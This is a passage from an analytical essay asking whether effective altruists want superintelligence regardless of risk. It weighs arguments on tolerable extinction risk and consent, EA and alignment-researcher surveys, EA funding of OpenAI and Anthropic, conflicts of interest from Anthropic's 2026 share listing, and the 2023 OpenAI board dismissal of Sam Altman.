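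Some risks are too small to need anyone's permission. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and puts his own at 2 per cent. He thinks that risk is worth taking because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give his own number, but says it is far below the current risk, which he judges to be well into double digits. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because at 2 per cent per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

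In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom's 2026 paper, Häggström notes that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", and thinks the omission suggests a "shockingly elitist mindset". Häggström admits that the medical rule of informed consent doesn't transfer easily to technology. If every person had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead, but if they don't, some people will bear risks they never agreed to. He therefore asks for the collective consent of "a solid majority of the world's population", given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. Toby Ord similarly demands that at least half of the world's people want superintelligence before anyone builds it.

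That is too harsh, since Bostrom told Kulveit that his analysis could inform the choice regardless of who should make it. Voters would need to know what they might gain and lose. But Bostrom's own results show why averaging people's interests can't replace a vote. By his reasoning, an 85-year-old with a failing heart should want to launch superintelligent AI years earlier than a healthy 20-year-old should, and someone has to decide between them. Häggström is 58, so in Bostrom's model he should be in more of a hurry than most people, but he strongly opposes rushing, partly because he cares about future generations.

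The people who decide may also be unusually willing to take risks. Binder points out that it is rational for selfish actors who value their own survival to accept bigger risks than humanity as a whole should. He therefore worries that spreading AI safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. If a technique cut the risk from 30 per cent to 10 per cent, someone might launch then instead of waiting until it fell to 2 per cent.

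Consent can also support speed. A ban would be imposed on people who are dying now and would rather accept the risk. If most of humanity voted to go ahead, Häggström would lose his main objection about legitimacy, though he could still argue that the choice was reckless.

### How much risk is too much

Barnett says he probably wouldn't cure ageing if it meant raising the chance of human extinction by about 40 percentage points. He favours speed because he thinks the real trade-off is much better than that.

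Bostrom also has limits on acceptable risk, though they are higher. In the simplest version of his timing model, people should never launch superintelligence if the risk of extinction is 99 per cent and safety research can't reduce it. When he discounts future years at 3 per cent a year, they should never launch at 50 per cent either, if research can't reduce the risk. When he also assumes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good, 80 per cent is the lowest starting risk in his results at which they should never launch.

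Bostrom says the highest tolerable probability of *misaligned* superintelligence is "plausibly as high as 100%", because a misaligned system might leave many people alive. A critic could quote this figure, but Bostrom isn't suggesting that people should accept certain death. If everyone is sure to die, the chance of enjoying the extra years is zero, however many there would have been.

So even the strongest case for speed supports only reading 3, that humanity should build superintelligence soon even at a high risk of disaster, and not reading 4, that no cost could outweigh building it. Still, most people would say that someone who accepted a 90 per cent chance of extinction wanted superintelligence at all costs, and in some versions of Bostrom's model, accepting that risk is the right choice if only people now alive count. But he doesn't claim that only they should count, so his paper is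 poor evidence that he holds reading 3 himself. Barnett is a better example because he does want AI sooner and accepts some extra risk to get it, though his position is much milder.

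## What surveys, funding and careers show

Barnett says that most effective altruists would rather slow AI down than speed it up. The few surveys on this support him, but they are small, and the people who answered chose to take part. None of the surveys included a question about whether humanity should build superintelligence despite a high risk of disaster, or how high a risk would be too high. They can show whether effective altruists want to speed AI up, but they don't directly measure how many hold reading 3 or 4.

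### How fast they want AI to arrive

*Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, which surveyed EA Forum users around August 2025, is the most direct evidence. Its organiser had noticed that people who wanted faster AI and people who wanted slower AI each claimed that effective altruists were on the other side. Only 39 people voted, placing themselves on a scale of 21 positions that ran from governments subsidising superintelligence everywhere and regulating nothing to nobody ever building AGI.

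| Position | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% |
| Pause AI now in some form | 26% |
| Pause after a particular event or threshold | 21% |
| Some other regulation | 31% |
| No regulation and no subsidy | 5% |
| Speed AI up in a safer US lab | 5% |

Three in five therefore wanted AGI never built, or AI paused either immediately or after some trigger. Two people (5 per cent) wanted to speed AI up, and both preferred a safer American lab. Nobody chose to speed it up everywhere, the position closest to the slogan. Even that choice would not have proved reading 4, since someone could make it because they thought the danger was tiny.

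One commenter favoured acceleration more than anyone else who had voted at the time of writing. They had chosen no regulation and no subsidy, but only as a temporary policy. Once AI agents became much better, the commenter wanted companies to be liable for harm and AIs to have economic rights.

A companion poll on LessWrong, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, let about 30 people vote on each position separately. An immediate worldwide pause on AI got the strongest support, while a pause by one country got almost none. The voters strongly opposed never building AGI, so most of them probably accept reading 1, that superintelligence would be good to have eventually. The organiser concluded that some critics are wrong to say rationalists want to accelerate AI to live forever, and others are wrong to say rationalists want no AGI at all.

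AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024, including some who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (AE Studio, 2024) reports that roughly two-thirds supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. The respondents are not all effective altruists, but the two groups overlap, and alignment researchers are the people critics most often accuse of helping to build superintelligence.

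A reader objected that the question combined two policies, so nobody can tell how many of the two-thirds wanted a complete pause. AE Studio replied that it had mainly wanted to know whether researchers found the current pace acceptable, and evidently most did not. Another reader found in the data that support was about 55 per cent among researchers who had published a paper on alignment and about 75 per cent among the rest. That reader had filled in the survey partly because AE Studio would donate $40 to charity for each response, and wasn't sure they qualified as an alignment researcher.

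Most of the researchers also rejected the idea that people should avoid alignment research if it might make AI more capable. This fits poorly with wanting a slowdown. AE Studio suggests that the researchers think companies are already improving AI so fast that alignment research adds little to its capabilities. This resembles the argument that somebody will build the technology anyway, applied to a single research project.

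### AI risk and digital minds

The EA Survey is much larger, and about 1,850 people answered its questions on causes in 2024. Pedersen and Moss, in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, report that AI risk and global health tied as the highest priority. About 70 per cent of respondents called each of them a top or near-top priority, while 35 per cent put AI risk in the very top category and 30 per cent put global health there. In the first survey, in 2015, global health was clearly ahead.

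These questions were about where the movement should put its resources, not how fast anyone should build AI. Someone who ranks AI risk first might support a ban, want to work at Anthropic, or both. Respondents who described themselves as highly engaged would give 39 per cent of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, while the less engaged would give 30 per cent and put far more into helping people alive now.

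One statement in the survey comes close to the belief that worries Hendrycks. Respondents rated their agreement with the claim that "most expected value in the future comes from digital minds' experiences", or from those of other non-biological beings. On average they mildly disagreed, with answers clustered around "strongly disagree" and "neither agree nor disagree". Agreement had risen since 2022 by only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

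That is evidence against the idea that effective altruists in general hope for a universe full of happy machines. But some did agree, and they tended to rank AI risk higher than others did. They may include the people Hendrycks has in mind, but the question doesn't distinguish those people from respondents who think that digital minds will matter enormously and that humans should flourish alongside them.

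Survey respondents also said whether they endorsed being roughly "risk-neutral", and the average answer was neutral. The question was about accepting a higher chance of having no impact at all, as a donor does when backing a long shot, not about accepting a risk that everyone dies. The result therefore doesn't show that many effective altruists would gamble with humanity, as a critic might conclude.

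AE Studio also surveyed about 250 people who spent more than five hours a week on an EA cause other than technical alignment. Respondents rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, and only about a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus. A commenter with access to data from the much larger EA Survey disputed that this was typical. In that survey, people who worked for EA organisations put AI risk and biosecurity first. The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference, because someone can consider a cause promising without thinking it should get the most money.

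AE Studio's more useful finding is that respondents misjudged each other. They predicted that other effective altruists would rate AI risk 4.4 out of 5 on average, but the actual average was 3.8. They also expected over 40 per cent to want longtermist causes as the primary focus, but only a quarter did. If active members overestimate how much their colleagues care about AI, outsiders who rely on conversations and famous figures are likely to do the same. Barnett's impression of what most of the community wants could be wrong for the same reason, though the polls match it.

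### What the field's leaders expect

In February 2026, organisers surveyed people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026) covers the 59 who agreed to publication. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, and the average was 34 per cent. Half of them gave at least even odds that AGI would arrive by 2033.

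Many of the people closest to the movement's work on AI expect a technology this dangerous within about a decade, but that doesn't mean they want it. One gloomily predicted that competition between companies and countries "means we build superintelligence", and couldn't see how humans would keep control of it.

Respondents were more likely to say that the field needed significantly more resources for advocacy, policy and pressure on companies than for technical safety research, which only 15 per cent chose. One respondent wanted to add a category for slowing, pausing or halting AI and would have given it "much more". This person accepted that a slowdown would be very hard to achieve, but thought the alternatives that go full speed ahead were fragile.

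Some of the comments give Williams and Hendrycks some support. One respondent did not count it as disempowerment if people deliberately handed power to a successor species that kept many of their values. Another said much the same about a future in which considered human preferences still had a major influence, "even if humans as they exist today aren't around". Someone who gives a low estimate of the risk may therefore be willing to accept a future that most people would call a disaster. These are two comments from 59 people, and both respondents insisted that human values must survive.

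Readers objected to calling these people the leaders of AI safety. One thought that the guests represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and that the organisers had chosen them partly because they shared a worldview. Another said that such a survey should reflect groups with distinct views, including PauseAI and MIRI. If the survey left out many people from those groups, it understates how many people in the field want AI stopped.

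### Whom the surveys miss

Surveys of effective altruists also miss people who have stopped using the name. According to *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an EA Forum post, many people who once called themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety, a shift that feels like "a tidal wave" from inside the movement. People who drop the label may be more committed to AI than those who keep it, and are probably more likely to work at a lab. The surveys don't show whether they are also keener to see superintelligence built.

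There is more evidence about the American public than about effective altruists. Rethink Priorities, which runs the EA Survey, surveyed about 5,600 US adults on their views of AI between February and April 2025. The best estimate of what effective altruists want depends on 39 votes.

Survey questions rarely match, but people outside effective altruism clearly worry about AI too. Most Americans in the *Politico* poll that Nolan and Forlini cite saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. We can't say whether the public is more or less worried than the summit's guests, whose median estimate was 25 per cent, because "moderate" isn't a number and the guests were asked about disempowerment, which is broader than destruction.

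### Whether the movement sped AI up

In October 2025, a commenter on the forum post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* concluded "with dismay" that most of EA wanted to race to superintelligence "safely", or at least that the people with most of its money, power and influence did. The organiser of the forum poll replied with its results, but admitted that ordinary users might not represent the people with money and power. We have to infer those people's views from what they have done.

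Effective altruists' conduct could support three different conclusions: that the movement sped up AI, that it has a financial conflict of interest, and that its members wanted superintelligence whatever the cost. Showing that it sped up AI requires working out what would have happened without it, regardless of anyone's motives. Showing a conflict of interest requires only that people in the movement gain when AI companies do well, even if this has never influenced them. Showing that members wanted superintelligence whatever the cost requires knowing what they chose when building superintelligence conflicted with something else they valued.

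OpenAI received early funding from the effective altruism movement. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from working with OpenAI on safety, rather than from the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI. Karnofsky left the board in 2021.

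Musk, Thiel and others had committed $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015, but OpenAI later said that it had received only about $130 million in donations altogether. Open Philanthropy's grant made up nearly a quarter of that, a substantial contribution to a young laboratory. However, Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, a year before GPT-3, and OpenAI would very likely have found a corporate backer without the grant.

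Effective altruists were more important to Anthropic. The $704 million that Gebru described came in two rounds. Jaan Tallinn led the first, of $124 million, in May 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried led the second, of $580 million, in April 2022. Much larger investors have since become the company's main backers. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and prominent venture capital firms among the biggest private shareholders. Anthropic's stock market listing raised more than a hundred times as much as those two rounds together.

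The early money still mattered because it helped establish the company before Amazon invested. Without Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, the founders might have gone to ordinary venture capitalists, who could have demanded that they release products sooner. They might also have failed to raise enough to train a competitive model, or stayed at OpenAI. Showing that EA money accelerated AI would require evidence about which of these was likely, such as whether other investors had turned the company down.

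Effective altruists who joined AI labs may have made more difference than grants. According to Nolan and Forlini, many went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed AI could both advance humanity and do great harm. In a WIRED essay, Gebru blames 80,000 Hours for steering people into the field. 80,000 Hours has recommended safety jobs at the labs but warned that other jobs there could do harm, so its advice has been more cautious than her criticism suggests. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* describes Joe Carlsmith's move, a prominent example of someone going from an EA funder to a lab.

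Attendees at the February summit broadly agreed that a shortage of talent, not money, limits AI safety. If so, the rest of the field loses a lot whenever a skilled person goes to a lab. One respondent to the summit survey said that most AI safety fellowships "act as internship programmes for the labs". The respondent thought this was fine but wanted the field to do more.

In the EA Forum poll, 27 voters also answered a second question, about personal conduct, and between 67 and 74 per cent of them thought it acceptable to work at an AI lab in some capacity. About half of those thought this could include making AI more capable, and the other half thought the work should be in safety. The organiser noticed that people seemed more tolerant of speeding AI up through their own jobs than through government policy. But people usually permit more than they recommend, and the organiser had asked what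 was permissible in a career but what was best in policy.

Critics should weigh all this against whatever the movement did to slow AI down. In an AFP report that eNCA republished, Nadav Brandes, a geneticist who attended the New York conference in October 2026, said that without the movement's pioneers nobody would take the dangers of AI very seriously today. That is an exaggeration, but the early warnings may have helped to produce laws and safety teams that slowed the companies down. They may also have persuaded investors that the technology was powerful. Nobody can add up these effects with much confidence. It seems likely that the movement sped up Anthropic, but far less certain that it brought superintelligence closer.

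### Who gains from Anthropic's share sale

The financial conflict of interest is much easier to demonstrate. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the listing made many people with ties to effective altruism very rich.

Anthropic's founders have distanced themselves from the effective altruist label. Dario Amodei said in a 2023 podcast interview that he didn't consider himself an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". In 2025, Daniela Amodei called the phrase "a bit of an outdated term". Shultz thinks the siblings "are full of it" and cites a *New York Times* investigation that traced Dario's involvement back to 2008, when he took an interest in GiveWell. The website for Daniela's wedding to Karnofsky said they were both "excited about effective altruism".

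Shultz also describes a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei explained how he was choosing between two charities for a $10,000 donation. One treated adults with tuberculosis and the other vaccinated African children. He first leaned towards the tuberculosis charity because he thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times as bad as an infant's, but he later changed his mind. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Jared Kaplan, another founder, remembers bonding with Amodei as a student over which charitable causes do the most good.

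This is how effective altruists think, so Shultz is right that the denials are somewhat unconvincing. But the post is about tuberculosis and vaccines, so it shows that Amodei shared the movement's approach to charity, but not whether he got his ambitions for AI from it.

The sums that could go to charity are enormous. The seven founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the offer price. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, relays an estimate by the news site TechCrunch made up of three other sources:

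- $80 billion in a Public Benefit Fund that Anthropic endowed with 5 per cent of its shares
- $23 billion in employees' pledges
- $53 billion from the company to match those pledges

Weinberg points out in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that shareholders bear the cost of the matching. None of the $156 billion had reached a charity when Faisal wrote, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

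Torres predicted in September that the listing would bring "billions and billions of dollars" to effective altruism. Some of it will probably go there. Employees have reportedly suggested they will give to EA-oriented organisations, and Pollard notes that some observers expect the movement's charities to see the biggest increases. But not all of the money should be counted as EA money. The Public Benefit Fund does not belong to any movement, and at least one founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a children's savings scheme.

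Even a modest stake in Anthropic creates a conflict of interest. The Public Benefit Fund holds about 847 million shares, so each $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the fund's value by about $847 million. When the price fell by 13 per cent on the second day of trading, the fund lost more than $10 billion on paper. Staff who have pledged shares, and the charities hoping to receive them, are in the same position on a smaller scale. A law that stopped Anthropic from training better models could reduce donations to a malaria charity by more than a recession would.

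Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, tried to limit the problem by moving their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. The causes the nonprofit supports will still benefit if Anthropic does well. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 to repay creditors, so those shares created no lasting tie of this kind. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on any one funder.

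Williams published his essay on the day the shares began trading. He gives two reasons for wanting "humanists" to take the lead. One is that the movement has "grown too close to AI companies", which the listing supports. The other is that the movement is too open to handing the future to AI, but that is a claim about beliefs, which a share price can't confirm.

Jaan Tallinn is the obvious counterexample to Williams. He led Anthropic's first investment round and also helped found the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. A person can therefore own part of a lab and still support people who would shut down its main project. These ties also have critics within the movement, since seven of the 27 voters in the forum poll thought it wrong to invest in AI companies at all.

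I think a conflict of interest is more likely to affect which policies seem realistic to people, and which friends they are willing to offend, than to make them lie. A person with Anthropic shares can sincerely support a slowdown and still find reasons to prefer a version the company can accept. By June 2026, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Anthropic itself wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Having that option would affect the company very little until somebody used it.

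To show that the money has changed anyone's position, a critic would need to compare what people said before and after they had shares, or compare shareholders with similar people who own no shares. Williams could be right about the danger even if no one's position has changed yet, because most of the money hasn't arrived.

### What they did when safety and building AI conflicted

The movement's spending doesn't suggest that it wants superintelligence above everything else. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and the EA community, according to Pollard. AlgorithmWatch puts its funding for AI safety research focused on alignment at $336 million as of 2025. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which directs money to health and poverty charities, to $1 billion,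 about three times that alignment funding.

Safety research is ambiguous evidence of motives, because a person who wanted superintelligence soon would also want it to work. OpenAI has paid for research on aligning superhuman AI since 2023, and few people take that as a sign that it wants to stop building AI. Grants to groups that campaign for a moratorium are better evidence, because someone who wanted superintelligence at all costs would have no reason to make them. David Sacks complains about these same grants.

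The clearest conflict between a lab's success and the wishes of people linked to EA came on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors behind the decision had ties to EA. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The other two were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora.

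The evidence that effective altruists removed Altman to slow AI down is poor, though many people assumed they had. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and said in March 2024 that the firm had traced the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has said that Altman withheld information from the board and that its members learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A director with no views about extinction could share these complaints about honesty.

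But the episode does show that the two directors were prepared to lose OpenAI. When executives warned that removing Altman could destroy the company, Toner reportedly answered that its destruction could be consistent with its mission of making sure that AGI benefits humanity. Someone who wanted superintelligence at all costs would be unlikely to say this about the company that then had the most capable AI models. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.
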